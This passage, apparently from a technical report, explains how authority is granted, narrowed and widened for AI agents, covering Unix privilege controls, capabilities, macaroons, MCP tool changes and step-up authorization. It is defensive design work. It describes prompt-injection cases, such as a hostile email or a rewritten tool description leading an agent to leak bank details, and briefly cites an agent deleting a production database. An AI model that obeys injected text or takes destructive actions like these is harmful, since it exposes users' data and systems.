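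The no_new_privs flag stops a process from gaining privileges by starting a program, but a more powerful outside process can still give it new authority, for instance by passing it a file that the outside process has already opened. An agent's harness is one such outside process. It could run all of the agent's commands under no_new_privs and still offer the agent an email tool a minute later, because the tool runs outside the restricted processes.

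OpenBSD, another Unix system, has a call named pledge that lets a process list the kinds of operation it will still need. A program might list only reading files and writing to connections that are already open. It can shorten the list later but never lengthen it, and if it tries anything not on the list, the kernel kills it. Many programs first open the files and connections they need, then use pledge to give up their other rights before they handle any data from outside. Meta's suggestion that an agent should lose its ability to send data before it opens bank details follows the same order.

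Inheritance is less strict than under no_new_privs. A copy made by fork keeps the promises, but a program started with execve begins without them by default. The parent can prevent this by setting a second list of promises for the programs it starts, or by giving up the right to start any. FreeBSD's Capsicum extends the idea with capabilities.

Both calls are hard to time for an agent. The developer of a mail program can know in advance that it won't need to open new files after startup. But when the clerk approves the invoice task, nobody knows whether the agent will need a supplier's website. If the harness blocks the web at the start, the agent can't check a price list. If it keeps the web available just in case, the restriction achieves very little.

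### Five kinds of trigger

The mechanisms differ in who decides as well as when. With setuid, an administrator decides once for all users, whereas on Android the person using the phone decides.

| Trigger | Example | Who decides, and when | How long the answer lasts | What child processes get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary crossed | User Account Control | The user, when a program needs the full administrator token | Until the process ends | The same token |
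| Time elapsed | sudo | The user, with a password, once five minutes have passed since the last use | Five minutes for new commands; a running command keeps its authority | The authority of the command that started them |
| New class of permission | Android permission groups; extension updates | The user, at the first request in a group or when an update adds warnings | Until the user revokes it; Android also withdraws it after months of disuse | All processes of an Android app share its permissions |
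| New program started | setuid | An administrator, in advance, by marking the file | Until the process ends or gives the authority up | The same effective user ID, unless the program gave it up first |
| Gain forbidden | no_new_privs; pledge | Nobody; the kernel refuses | As long as the process runs | The same restriction, though under pledge a newly started program escapes it by default |

User Account Control, sudo and setuid all let a child process share its parent's authority without a new decision. A harness that treated subagents this way would never prompt the clerk about step 2 of the invoice task. A timer would eventually prompt the clerk, but at a moment unrelated to what the agent was doing. It might interrupt the agent while it added up a column, then fail to prompt two minutes later when the agent attached the bank details to an email.

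### The assumption of fixed code

All these designs attach approval to the program, on the assumption that its code will stay the same afterward. For example, Windows checks who published a program before showing its consent prompt. The prompt's background is gray if the program came from Windows or a verified publisher, and yellow if the program is unsigned or untrusted. The publisher's name is useful evidence when the publisher has already written everything the program can do, but it gives the user no information about what the program will do next.

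Unix systems have safeguards to keep the assumption true. Linux removes the set-user-ID bit from a program file when an ordinary user's process writes to it, so a changed program loses its special status until someone grants it again. Linux also ignores the bit on scripts, which a separate interpreter has to open. On older systems that honored the bit, an attacker could swap the script after the kernel had checked it and before the interpreter opened it. A sudo rule can also include a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the program's contents, so that the rule stops applying if even one byte changes.

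None of these checks would detect that an agent had stopped doing the job it was approved for. The harness and the model could be byte-for-byte identical on the day the agent compares invoices correctly and on the day a hostile email persuades it to send out the bank details, so a digest would match on both days. The sequence of calls would differ, but that sequence did not exist when the clerk approved the task.

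Like agents, ordinary programs respond to what they read. A browser runs code from every site it visits, so it confines each site's code and asks separately before a site can use the camera. A command shell is even closer to an agent, since it will run any command. Operating systems accept this because they assume that the person at the keyboard chooses each command. But when a person opens a shell for an agent, the agent chooses the commands. User Account Control asks for approval only once, when the shell starts, before either the person or the agent knows which commands will follow.

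The August 2026 Windows update that began the rollout of Administrator Protection also included an early version of labels for AI agents. An authorized component can attach a label to an agent's process, and Windows protects the label and passes it to every child process. According to Microsoft, when one of these processes signs in through Windows' account service, the request includes the label. A company's systems could then identify the request as coming from an agent, even if the agent had started another program to make it. The update also added a sandbox meant for coding agents and model-written code, but neither the labels nor the sandbox adds an approval prompt.

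## Can authority be built so that it only shrinks?

With no_new_privs or pledge, a process can give up authority for good, but it has to begin with everything it will need. In capability-based security, by contrast, a program begins with almost no authority and gains more only when another program that already has that authority passes it on. If there is no other way to gain authority, the person who approves the first grant knows an upper limit on the authority that can follow from it, however many agents the work passes through.

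### Capabilities

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, in a design for a hypothetical operating system, according to *Early Capability Architectures*. Their design gives each computation a list of capabilities, which are unforgeable references. Each capability points to an object, such as a segment of memory, and records what the computation may do with it. Programs refer to an object by its position in the list, so they can't refer to one that isn't there. When a computation starts another one, it can grant only capabilities from its own list, with the same rights or fewer. For instance, it can let the new computation run a piece of code but not read it.

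Most operating systems instead let a program name any file and then check whose program is asking. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, a thesis on combining programs that may not trust each other, shows the difference with two Unix commands that copy a file:

`cp foo.txt bar.txt`

`cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

The cp program receives the names of two files and opens them itself, so it needs the authority to open any file the user might name. With cat, the user's shell opens the two files and hands over the open files, which Unix calls file descriptors, so cat needs only the right to read one file and write the other. Unix still runs both programs with all of the user's authority, though cat doesn't need it.

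An agent's tool calls usually work like the Unix command cp. The model writes a file name or an address as text, and the harness opens it with authority that covers far more than that one file or address.

### The confused deputy

Separating a file's name from the right to use it can cause trouble even when every program works as intended. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. Staff also had the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used. It wrote these to a file called STAT in SYSX, so staff gave it a license to write to any file in that directory.

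SYSX also contained BILL, the company's billing information. Then this happened:

1. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output.
2. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing.
3. The operating system saw that the compiler had a license for SYSX, and agreed.
4. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing information.

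The compiler had some authority from the user and some from the company. It was supposed to use the user's authority to write the debugging output and the company's to write the statistics, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which authority to use for each.

Hardy also asks when the program became wrong. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its authors finished it. It became wrong when staff added the license, because the new authority made this trusted code dangerous even though the code itself had not changed.

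The obvious fixes didn't work. The compiler couldn't refuse files in other directories, because users had good reasons to name them. Checking for BILL would have left other sensitive files in SYSX unprotected. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more than two.

With capabilities, the compiler would hold a capability to STAT, and a user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability to the output file. The user has no capability to the billing file, BILL, and so can't hand one over, which means nobody has to write a special check for that file.

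*Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) describes an agent with a user's credential as the same kind of deputy, except that a model generates its judgment. In the invoice task, a supplier who emails the agent to ask for a competitor's contract is like the user who typed the name of the billing file. The supplier provides only a name, and the agent opens the contract with the clerk's authority. Preventing this requires keeping the supplier's requests apart from the clerk's. A model can't do that reliably, so the harness would have to, for example by letting the agent's reply to a supplier include only files which that supplier had sent.

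### A limit on every chain of grants

Attenuation means passing on some or all of the authority one holds, and never more. In terms of sets, the child's set is a subset of the parent's. Let *H*₀ be the root grant, which is the authority a person approves at the start. Let *H*₁ be what the first agent passes to a subagent, *H*₂ what that subagent passes on, and so forth, with

*H*ₙ₊₁ ⊆ *H*ₙ

at every step. Then *H*ₙ ⊆ *H*₀ for every *n*, by induction:

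- For *n* = 0, the claim is *H*₀ ⊆ *H*₀, which is true.
- Suppose that *H*ₙ ⊆ *H*₀. Everything in *H*ₙ₊₁ is in *H*ₙ, and therefore in *H*₀, so *H*ₙ₊₁ ⊆ *H*₀.

Even the hundredth subagent in a chain can't hold anything that the person did not grant at the start.

The proof is short because the hard part is making its premise true. Miller lists the ways a program called Bob can get a reference to another called Carol. Bob may have had the reference from the beginning, or may have created Carol. Bob's creator may have had the reference and supplied it when creating Bob. Otherwise, something that can already reach both programs has to pass the reference to Bob. In each case, access comes from earlier access or from creating something new. A system has to rule out every other route, and many don't. In C++, for example, a program can turn an ordinary number into a reference.

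The limit also offers little protection when the root grant is too broad. At PocketOS, the root grant already included permission to delete the database, so the limit protected no one even though the agent never exceeded it.

The proof implies that when an agent passes on authority from within the root grant, the extent of that authority needs no new approval, because the person has already accepted at least that much. There may be other reasons to ask, such as who will receive the authority. Authority from outside the root grant always needs a new approval, because nobody has accepted it yet.

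The number of times the rule prompts the user depends on how much the root grant includes. In the invoice task, the clerk's grant covers reading four kinds of document and writing one spreadsheet. Web fetch at step 1 is outside that grant, so the clerk must approve it, even though the orchestrator added the tool and the agent never asked for it. If the clerk approves, the agent can pass web fetch to a subagent at step 2 without another prompt. Email at step 3 is also outside the grant, so the clerk gets a second prompt. If the clerk had instead approved everything in the orchestrator's toolbox at the start, including email, there would have been no prompts.

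### Tokens that a holder can only narrow

An operating system can guard a list of capabilities inside one machine, but an online service needs something it can send over a network. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes tokens much like website cookies, except that any holder can add restrictions, called caveats, and nobody who receives the restricted token can remove them.

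Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that computes a short signature from a message and a secret key. Someone who sees the signature can't work backward to the key. In the paper's example, a service stores data in numbered chunks. Let *K* be the service's secret key and *r* a random number that identifies the token:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *r*)

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "chunk ∈ {100..500}")

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "operation == read")

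The original token contains *r* and *s*₀ and gives access to every chunk. Its holder can compute *s*₁ without contacting the service, then give someone a token that contains *r*, the caveat about chunks and *s*₁, but not *s*₀. That person can add the read-only caveat in the same way and pass the result on. When someone presents a token, the service recomputes the chain from *K*, compares the last signature, and checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

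To write to a chunk, the last holder would need a token without the read-only caveat. That token's signature is *s*₁, which the holder can't compute from *s*₂, the only signature it has. Widening the range of chunks would require *s*₀, which it also can't compute, so the holder can only add more caveats.

With a token like this, PocketOS could have made a copy that only allowed adding and removing web domains, and stored that copy instead of the original. The hosting provider would have had to support macaroons, because the service that receives a token checks its caveats.

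A caveat can also require fresh proof from another service, such as proof that a user is logged in or that an abuse-detection service has approved the request. A grant can therefore include its own requirement for new approval. For example, the invoice agent could hold an email token that works only with proof that the clerk approved the message being sent. If the agent passed this token to a subagent, the subagent couldn't remove the condition.

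Macaroons are better at limiting what a token can do than at limiting who has it. Anyone who obtains one can use it, unless a caveat ties it to a specific user or machine. An agent that can send text can also send a token, for instance in an email. This also matters for agent protocols, where designers have proposed similar credentials for delegation.

### Capability mode

On a single machine, FreeBSD's Capsicum turns file descriptors into capabilities. A program first opens the files and connections it needs, and it can limit each descriptor to certain operations, such as reading. It then enters capability mode. From then on, the kernel refuses requests that use machine-wide names, such as a file's full path, so the process has to work through the descriptors it holds. It can't leave capability mode, and any process it creates starts in it.

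In capability mode, a program that opens files by name, as cp does, fails, but one that receives files already open, as cat does, can work. A process can still gain authority during a task if another process passes it a new descriptor, but only authority that the other process already has. In a harness built this way, the component that passes descriptors would be the natural place for an approval prompt.

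### Taking authority back

Attenuation limits what a parent passes on, but a parent may also want to withdraw authority later. A plain capability doesn't expire, so once Alice gives Bob a reference to Carol, he can use it indefinitely.

Miller describes a method for revoking access that Redell published in 1974. Alice creates a caretaker program, which forwards Bob's messages to Carol, and a gate program, which can switch the caretaker off. She gives Bob the caretaker and keeps the gate. Bob can use the caretaker as if it were Carol until Alice closes the gate. After that, he still has permission to send messages to the caretaker, but he no longer has any authority over Carol. Some researchers had concluded that capability systems could not support revocation, which Miller attributes to their looking only at permissions. An agent's tool calls already pass through its harness, so the harness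 can act as a caretaker for those tools.

A caretaker fails if Carol replies with a direct reference to herself, because Bob can then bypass it. To prevent this, Alice can use what Miller calls a membrane, which wraps every reference that passes through it in either direction, so that she can revoke them all by closing one gate.

If the caretaker runs on Carol's machine and the network connection fails, Alice's instruction to switch it off never arrives and Bob keeps his access. Miller's solution is for the caretaker to switch itself off after losing contact with Alice for a fixed time. With macaroons, a service can issue tokens that last only seconds, or require fresh proof that nobody has revoked them. None of these methods can undo a disclosure, such as when an agent has already sent the bank details to a supplier.

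### Choosing a file as the grant

If all authority from outside the root grant needs approval, a program that starts with very little might need constant prompts. A powerbox is a trusted part of the system that avoids many of these prompts. It lets the user choose an object, which they would do anyway, and treats that choice as approval to give the program access to the object.

Miller's example combines two experimental systems, a desktop called CapDesk and a tool called Polaris, which runs ordinary programs such as Excel in separate accounts with little authority. To edit a spreadsheet, Doug double-clicks on it, selects it in a dialog or drags it to Excel. The desktop, which has all of Doug's authority, then gives Excel's account access to that one file. Doug doesn't have to approve the access in a second window, because he already gave permission by choosing the file. According to Miller,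 Polaris users regularly ran spreadsheets with macros enabled, since a malicious macro could reach so little.

In contrast, Android's microphone dialog appears after the user has tapped the record button, so the user expresses the same decision twice. The answer usually covers every later recording too, whereas Doug's choice covers one file.

The clerk could start the invoice task in a similar way, by dragging the month's invoices and the relevant contracts into the agent's window. This works as long as a person picks the files. But people often use an agent so that they don't have to look for the right file. If the clerk asks the agent to find the contract that applies to an invoice, the agent needs access to all the contracts, or it has to ask the clerk a question.

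### When a subset is still too much

An agent can do serious harm without exceeding its root grant. Miller considers the email program the worst case among programs that ordinary users run regularly, because even the least authority it needs is a dangerous combination. The least authority the invoice agent needs after step 3 is also dangerous, because the agent could leak the bank details even if no delegation went wrong.

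Agents can also combine what they hold. Suppose that the clerk's root grant includes both reading the bank details (*u*₁) and sending web requests (*u*₂), and that the orchestrator gives each to a different subagent. Neither subagent can leak the bank details alone. If they can exchange messages, together they can. The limit set by the root grant still holds in terms of Spera's closure, since

*H*₁ ∪ *H*₂ ⊆ *H*₀ implies cl(*H*₁ ∪ *H*₂) ⊆ cl(*H*₀),

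where *H*₁ and *H*₂ are now the two subagents' sets. Adding an ability never removes anything from the closure, so a smaller set can't reach more than a larger one. What fails is the tighter limit that the orchestrator meant to put on each subagent. The situation is worse if two people each approve one of the agents. There is then no common root grant, and the leak lies outside what either person agreed to. Someone who approves an agent therefore needs to know which other agents it can talk to.

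A set of permissions also doesn't show how often an agent uses each one. Wei and Xiong give the example of two agents that are each allowed one purchase and together make two. If the user wanted one purchase in total, the agents need a shared counter, and each has to reserve a purchase before making it.

The hardest problem in practice is choosing the root grant. The authority a program needs changes as it runs, and Miller argues for granting it "just-in-time, not excess authority just-in-case". Someone who has to approve everything at the start has a strong reason to grant excess authority. The clerk might include email in case a supplier has forgotten an order number, and the rule would then never require another approval for email. A designer who judges a system by how few prompts it produces will favor large root grants, although these give the least protection.

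Fitting the grant to the agent's plan doesn't solve this, because the plan itself may need more access than the task does. Wei and Xiong describe an agent that has to write a report from approved records, and can either write it locally or send the records to an outside analysis service. Even a grant limited to what the second plan needs would disclose the records to the service, which the first plan doesn't require. Checking a root grant properly therefore means asking whether a less intrusive plan would do the job.

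### The subset rule in agent designs of 2026

Wei and Xiong apply attenuation to effects instead of tools. In their model, a grant covers the data an agent may read and disclose, the changes it may make and the money it may spend on a task. They state five results, including that delegation can only narrow authority, and give an explicit assumption for each. Shared limits hold when agents work at the same time only if the system reserves part of a budget in a single step that no other agent can interrupt. The checks on tool calls are sound only if the description of each tool's effects is true, which is hard to guarantee when an outside server can change what a tool does and keep its name. Wei and Xiong have not measured the model in operation.

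Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, has a checker compute the limit each time an agent acts. An agent's effective authority is the intersection of the sets along its delegation chain,

*H*₀ ∩ *H*₁ ∩ … ∩ *H*ₙ,

leaving out anything that has expired. This is a subset of *H*₀ even if someone along the chain makes a mistake. If an administrator gives a subagent a permission that its parent lacks, the intersection removes it.

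The intersection can also remove too much authority. Tallam presents it as a solution to the confused deputy, and it would have protected Tymshare's billing file, because the user had no right to write to it. But the user had no right to write to the statistics file either, so the compiler could not have recorded its statistics. Hardy's solution lets the compiler keep its own capability to write to the statistics file.

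Tallam goes beyond the subset rule by making authority depend on what has happened in the session. An agent that has read confidential material can lose the right to send anything outside the company for the rest of the session. This addresses leaks in which each step is permitted on its own. Tallam argues for the architecture's main guarantees but doesn't formally prove them. In tests of the part that makes the decisions, attenuation worked correctly on every trial and a decision took less than ten microseconds, which is fast enough for a harness to repeat the calculation at every call. Tallam leaves a test of the full system on a live agent benchmark to later work.

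Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, applies the rule to agent skills. Each skill declares the capabilities it needs, and Bhardwaj proves that no skill can acquire more authority than the closure of what it declares. The proof assumes that authority passes only through capabilities, and the attacker model assumes a perfect sandbox.

Bhardwaj also tested a scanner that checks skills before installation, using 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills. It raised no false alarms, and its overall score implies that it missed 20 of the malicious skills. These results are little evidence for or against the theorem, because the scanner doesn't enforce capabilities while a skill runs. Analysis of how information flows through the skills found nothing that simple pattern matching had missed.

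When Bhardwaj surveyed agents in February 2026, many ran in environments far from the one the theorem requires. On OpenClaw, the largest open-source agent framework, a skill ran with all of the agent's system privileges, and its author did not have to declare any capabilities.

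## What happens when tools appear or change during a task?

The subset rule compares every later grant with a fixed root grant. But the root grant may change when an agent uses tools from an outside server, because the server's operator can add, remove or rewrite tools while the agent is working. Suppose the clerk in the invoice task lets the agent use a delivery company's server to check whether goods arrived. If the clerk agreed to "the tools on that server", the delivery company can change what the agreement covers by changing its tools.

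### How an agent learns about tools

Under MCP, the harness requests a server's tool list and receives a definition of each tool. The definition contains a name, a plain-language description and a schema specifying the arguments the tool accepts. It can also contain annotations, which are the server's own hints about the tool's behavior, such as whether it only reads data. The harness passes the definitions to the model, which uses them to choose which tool to call and which arguments to send.

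Before July 2026, the list of tools could depend on the session, a period of contact between harness and server that each product defined differently. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that ended this dependence, gives the example of a database server that first offers a tool called `connect_database`. After the agent calls it, the server adds `query` and `list_tables` to the list. An agent could therefore gain tools by using one it already had.

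The revision of 28 July 2026 removed sessions from the protocol. A server's tool list must no longer vary by connection or change as a side effect of another request, although it may still depend on the access token. The database server now has to list all three tools from the start. Its `query` tool fails without a connection ID, which the agent gets by calling `connect_database`.

Alexander's main reason for the change was efficiency. If a tool list can't vary by session, an orchestrator can fetch it once and share it with every subagent. The change also helps whoever approves the task, because they can now see at the start the tools that an agent could previously unlock partway through. Servers that haven't migrated use the earlier version of the protocol, so a harness may still encounter tool lists that grow during a task.

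### What the protocol requires after a change

The operator can still change the tool list over time, for instance by releasing a new version of the server. A harness can learn of this through a change notice, which it has had to request since the July revision of the Model Context Protocol. A server built to that revision must not send any kind of notice the harness didn't request. A change notice shows only that the list has changed, so the harness has to fetch the list again to see how. In the protocol's software kit for Python, the server sends each notice only once. A harness that loses its connection has to subscribe again and fetch a fresh list.

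Each list also comes with a cache lifetime, which is how long the harness may treat its copy as fresh. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) describes this as a hint, since the server may change its tools sooner. A notice makes the copy stale immediately. Suppose a harness that hasn't subscribed to notices fetches a list at 10:00 with a lifetime of five minutes, and the operator rewrites a tool at 10:01. If the agent needs the list at 10:04, the harness will give it the old definition, but any call to the tool will run the new code. The harness should fetch the list again when it next needs it after 10:05.

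The official Model Context Protocol page on tools does not require the harness to compare new tool definitions with the old ones or to ask anyone about them. A diagram in the July text shows the harness fetching the list again after a notice, but the page does not require this. Its more general advice on consent is that the harness should ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. The page also requires the harness to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

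The previous revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), required applications to get explicit consent before invoking any tool, but acknowledged that the protocol could not enforce this. Even a strict consent rule does not settle how long consent lasts. A harness could ask the user about a tool once, accept a completely different definition of it an hour later, and still have the user's consent on record under the tool's name.

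### Does a new tool reach an agent that is already running?

When a server sends notice that its tools have changed, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fetches the new list without reconnecting, according to Anthropic. If the fetch fails, it keeps the old tools until a later attempt succeeds. If the stream that carries these notices keeps closing, Claude Code reopens it up to five times in an hour, then waits about six hours before trying again. During that wait, the agent works from the last list it has unless someone reconnects the server.

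The permission rules determine whether the new tool then runs without an approval prompt. A rule that allows the whole server also covers the new tool.

In *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, however, a user of Cursor, another coding agent, reported that its command-line version ignored notices of tool changes, so new tools became available only after a restart. The user wanted them to become available during the session, so that a server could start with one tool for finding others and add the rest on demand. The July revision no longer allows a call to the first tool to add the others.

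According to OpenAI, its Responses API, an interface for building agents, requests a server's tool list when the model decides to use that server. An older forum post, *MCP dynamic tools not always available in Responses API*, described a server that added a calculator after the model had called a greeting tool. The server's logs showed that OpenAI had fetched the updated list, but the model never used the calculator and seemed not to have received it. This is a single report, and the API may have changed since.

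### Freezing, asking and trusting

Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, lets a developer choose among three responses to new tools. The developer writes a configuration that names the agent's MCP servers and sets a policy for their tools. Anthropic's *Permission policies* says that running sessions keep the toolset configuration they started with. If an administrator adds a server to the agent's configuration at noon, a session that began at eleven doesn't get it.

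According to Anthropic's *Session operations*, a developer can replace the tools and servers of a single session while it is idle. If the agent is working, the developer has to interrupt it first. The session's model, original system prompt and skills can't change after it starts. Because the agent has to stop before it gains a tool this way, the developer's application can use the pause to ask the user for approval.

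An agent's tools can change even if its configuration doesn't. By default, the service enables every tool a server exposes, according to Anthropic's *MCP connector*. A server can therefore grow from five tools to fifty without any change to a configuration that allows all of them. Anthropic's documentation doesn't specify whether a running session rereads the server's tool list. Either way, a developer can keep the set of tools fixed by turning tools off by default and enabling the wanted ones by name. Any tool the operator adds later then stays off until someone reviews it.

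The service also asks for approval before it runs tools from an MCP server, unless the developer changes the default. The session pauses and waits indefinitely for an answer. Anthropic's reason is that a tool newly added to a server should not run without approval. Built-in tools run without approval by default. They include a shell, which can do far more than most tools on an MCP server, so the defaults depend on who can change a tool rather than how much damage it can do.

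A developer can catch new tools from a server by allowing the familiar ones by name and leaving the server's default at "ask". The person is then prompted only for tools with new names. Asking before every call would also catch new tools, but the person would have to approve the familiar ones each time.

The remaining choice is to set the whole server to "allow", so that its new tools run as soon as the agent can call them. The operator can then enlarge *H*₀, the root grant in the subset rule, without telling the person who approved it. Every subagent may still hold a subset of *H*₀, but no person has accepted the enlarged limit.

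| Response | A server adds a tool | A tool changes but keeps its name | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enable only named tools | It stays off until a developer enables it | It keeps its existing setting | The agent can't use a new tool that would help |
| Ask before each call | It waits for an answer | It also waits, but the person may not know that it changed | Familiar tools cause prompts too |
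| Trust the whole server | It can run without a question | It can run without a question | The operator decides what the agent may do |

It is also hard to justify trusting a server by reviewing it alone, because several servers can together supply the lethal trifecta. In a comment quoted in a Model Context Protocol (2026) post on annotations, a reader suggests labeling each tool with which parts of the trifecta it supplies, so that the harness can block any run from combining all three. But a label supplied by a server is only as reliable as that server, so the harness or its administrator would have to label the tools of untrusted servers.

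### When the tool set is supposed to grow

Some agents are designed to load tools throughout a task, using a search tool like the one in Anthropic's kit. By default, Claude Code starts with only the names of MCP tools and each server's general instructions, because full definitions take up space in the text the model reads. If a server finishes connecting while the agent is working, the agent can find and call that server's tools without waiting for the user's next message.

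It would make little sense to ask for approval whenever the agent loads a definition. The agent could already have loaded and called the tool, so its eventual authority hasn't changed, and it may read the definition without ever using the tool. What the person approved, if they approved anything, was the catalog from which the agent can choose. Let *K*₀ be the catalog at the time of approval. Loading a tool *t* falls within that approval if

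*t* ∈ *K*₀.

If the operator added *t* later, it is not in *K*₀, even though the agent finds and loads it in exactly the same way as an original tool. The harness has to keep a record of the original catalog to tell which tools were added later.

This rule depends on the person knowing what is in the catalog. The clerk might see the agent reading emails and writing a spreadsheet without realizing that the catalog also contains a tool for sending email. Step 3 of the invoice task would still produce no prompt, because the tool was there from the beginning. MCP advises applications to make clear which tools they expose to the model. With tool search, a list of the currently loaded definitions would show only a small part of what the agent can use. The harness would need to show the whole catalog, or the administrator could remove tools that an invoice check is unlikely to need.

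Agents load skills in a similar way, reading the full instructions only when a task needs them. But a skill often adds no permissions, because its instructions are text and its scripts run through a shell the agent already has. The agent's behavior can still change a great deal while its list of permissions stays the same, as the experiments with pairs of skills showed, so an approver has to consider what the skills contain. Approving "the latest version" of a skill lets whoever publishes it decide what it contains.

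### When the name stays the same

A tool's description can also change while its name and schema stay the same. Suppose the delivery company's tool has a free-text argument called `query`, and the company uses the tool's description to instruct the model to enter an order number. The company then rewrites the description to recommend pasting in the full invoice, which gives better matches. The agent may now send the company prices and bank details that it never sent before.

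MCProspero's *RFC 001* (2026), from a company with its own tool platform, points out that ordinary software versioning misses this problem, because rewording alone can change how a model uses a tool. API Evangelist (2026), a site about software interfaces, recommends that operators give as much notice of a new description as of a new schema. It also advises them to give the tool list its own version number, since descriptions can change even when the underlying service doesn't.

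MCProspero's own solution is to have the server detect when an agent is using an old definition and include instructions for handling it in the tool's reply. This is convenient for operators because they don't have to change the harness, but it is a drawback for approval. The new instructions reach the model as an ordinary result, so a harness that checks only definitions won't detect them.

API Evangelist considers removing a tool the most severe change an operator can make, because agents that depend on it stop working. But removal is usually the least worrying change for approval, because it reduces the agent's authority. A harness that requested approval for every change to the tool list would therefore make some requests that don't protect anyone.

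### Fingerprints and pinned versions

A harness can detect a new description by storing a fingerprint of the definition that someone approved. Let *d* be that definition and *F* a hash function, which computes a digest like the one in a sudo rule. The harness stores *F*(*d*). When it next fetches the definition and receives *d*′, it asks for a new approval if

*F*(*d*′) ≠ *F*(*d*).

The fingerprint has to cover everything that can influence the model or the harness, including the description, schemas and annotations. It should also cover extra settings, such as a mark that makes Claude Code ask a person before every call to a tool, even in permissive modes. The server sets that mark, and a later definition could drop it. The server's general instructions need a separate fingerprint. The harness should also record the server's address, because two servers can offer tools with the same name,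 and MCP doesn't guarantee that server names are unique. The harness has to arrange the fields in a fixed order, or it may treat an identical definition as new.

| What changes | Comparing names | Comparing schemas | Comparing full fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server adds a tool | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| A tool accepts a new argument | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| A description gets new wording | Missed | Missed | Detected |
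| The code changes behind the same definition | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Correcting a spelling mistake changes a fingerprint just as adding an instruction does. Fingerprint changes also correspond poorly to changes in the agent's authority. In the delivery example, the new description makes the agent more likely to disclose an invoice, but the agent could always have pasted one into the free-text argument. If the company instead changes its code to forward every query to an outside firm, the agent can cause something it couldn't cause before, but the fingerprint stays the same. Checking the fingerprint is still worthwhile because descriptions strongly influence what a model does, but a match is not evidence that the tool works as it did.

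Pinning a version works better for a server that runs on the user's own machine than for a remote one. The user can install one exact release and check a digest of its files to detect any change. Even then, the program may pass its requests to an online service that someone else can alter. With a remote server, the harness doesn't receive the code, only a definition, the results of its calls, and a version number if the operator supplies one. The operator can keep the definition and version number the same while replacing all the software behind them.

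A tool's definition can also be wrong without changing. MCProspero cites a study of 10,240 MCP servers in which about 13% had significant mismatches between descriptions and code. A fingerprint would not reveal a mismatch that existed when it was taken, because it only detects later changes.

API Evangelist recommends testing what a tool does, because comparing schemas can't reveal a change in meaning. A harness could send the delivery tool the same old order number every morning and check that the answer hasn't changed. This would catch many accidental changes, but it wouldn't show whether the server had kept a copy of the query. A dishonest operator could also treat test queries differently from real ones.

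The harness does control what it sends, so it could check that each call to the delivery tool contains only an order number in the expected format, and block the call or ask the clerk if it contains anything else. This check would still work after any change to the server's code or description, because the company can't forward bank details it never received. It wouldn't stop the server from returning false or hostile text, so the harness would still have to treat the tool's replies as untrusted input.

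## How is a running agent given wider permission?

When an agent tries something it isn't allowed to do, the server or the harness refuses the call, and in many systems the refusal leads directly to a request for wider permission. This happens in step 3 of the invoice task, when the agent tries to email a supplier without permission to send email. If the clerk agrees, the permission may cover that one message, all email until the task ends, or all the agent's future email, depending on the system.

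### Step-up authorization

Suppose the company keeps its files and its mail behind one MCP server, and the agent has an access token with the scope `files:read`. It now tries to save the spreadsheet on that server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* describes what should happen next:

1. The server refuses the call with the error `insufficient_scope` and names the scope the call needs, here `files:write`.
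2. The client, which is the part of the harness that talks to the server, takes the union of the scopes it requested earlier and the scopes in the refusal.
3. The client sends the user to the authorization server, which issues tokens, with a request for the whole set. If the user consents, the client receives a new token.
4. The client retries the original call. If it keeps failing, the client gives up after a few attempts.

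This is step-up authorization, in which an agent obtains a token with more scopes after a server refuses a request because its current token lacks the required scopes. The agent goes through the same steps when it later tries to email a supplier.

| The agent's call | Scope named in the refusal | Scopes in the token afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | None, since the call succeeds | `files:read` |
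| Save the spreadsheet | `files:write` | `files:read`, `files:write` |
| Email a supplier | `mail:send` | `files:read`, `files:write`, `mail:send` |

Let *Q*ₙ be the set of scopes the client has requested after *n* refusals, and *M*ₙ₊₁ the scopes named in the next one. Then

*Q*ₙ₊₁ = *Q*ₙ ∪ *M*ₙ₊₁, and so *Q*ₙ ⊆ *Q*ₙ₊₁.

Attenuation has the opposite form, *H*ₙ₊₁ ⊆ *H*ₙ. Each time the user consents to a request, the token gains scopes, and no step in the flow removes any. After emailing the supplier, the agent opens the next invoice with a token that can still send mail. If that invoice contains hostile instructions to send mail, the agent already has permission to carry them out.

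Accumulating scopes is practical because a server may name only the scopes for the current call. If the client requested only those, it would get a token for email that could no longer open files, and the user would soon face another prompt. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that the July revision clarified this point, and connects it to long tasks that need more privileges as new information comes in. The revision also explains how clients can request refresh tokens, which let them obtain new access tokens without involving the user. The client can renew the same scopes this way, so an access token's expiry doesn't reliably reduce the client's permissions.

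When an agent needs a new scope under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the client requests it along with every scope it has already requested, whether or not the user granted them. Read literally, this rule means that if a user refuses `mail:send` in the morning and the agent needs a different scope in the afternoon, the afternoon's request will include `mail:send` again. Android stops showing a permission dialog after repeated denials, but MCP only advises clients to limit retries and keep track of failed attempts at the same operation.

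### Proof that a person is still there

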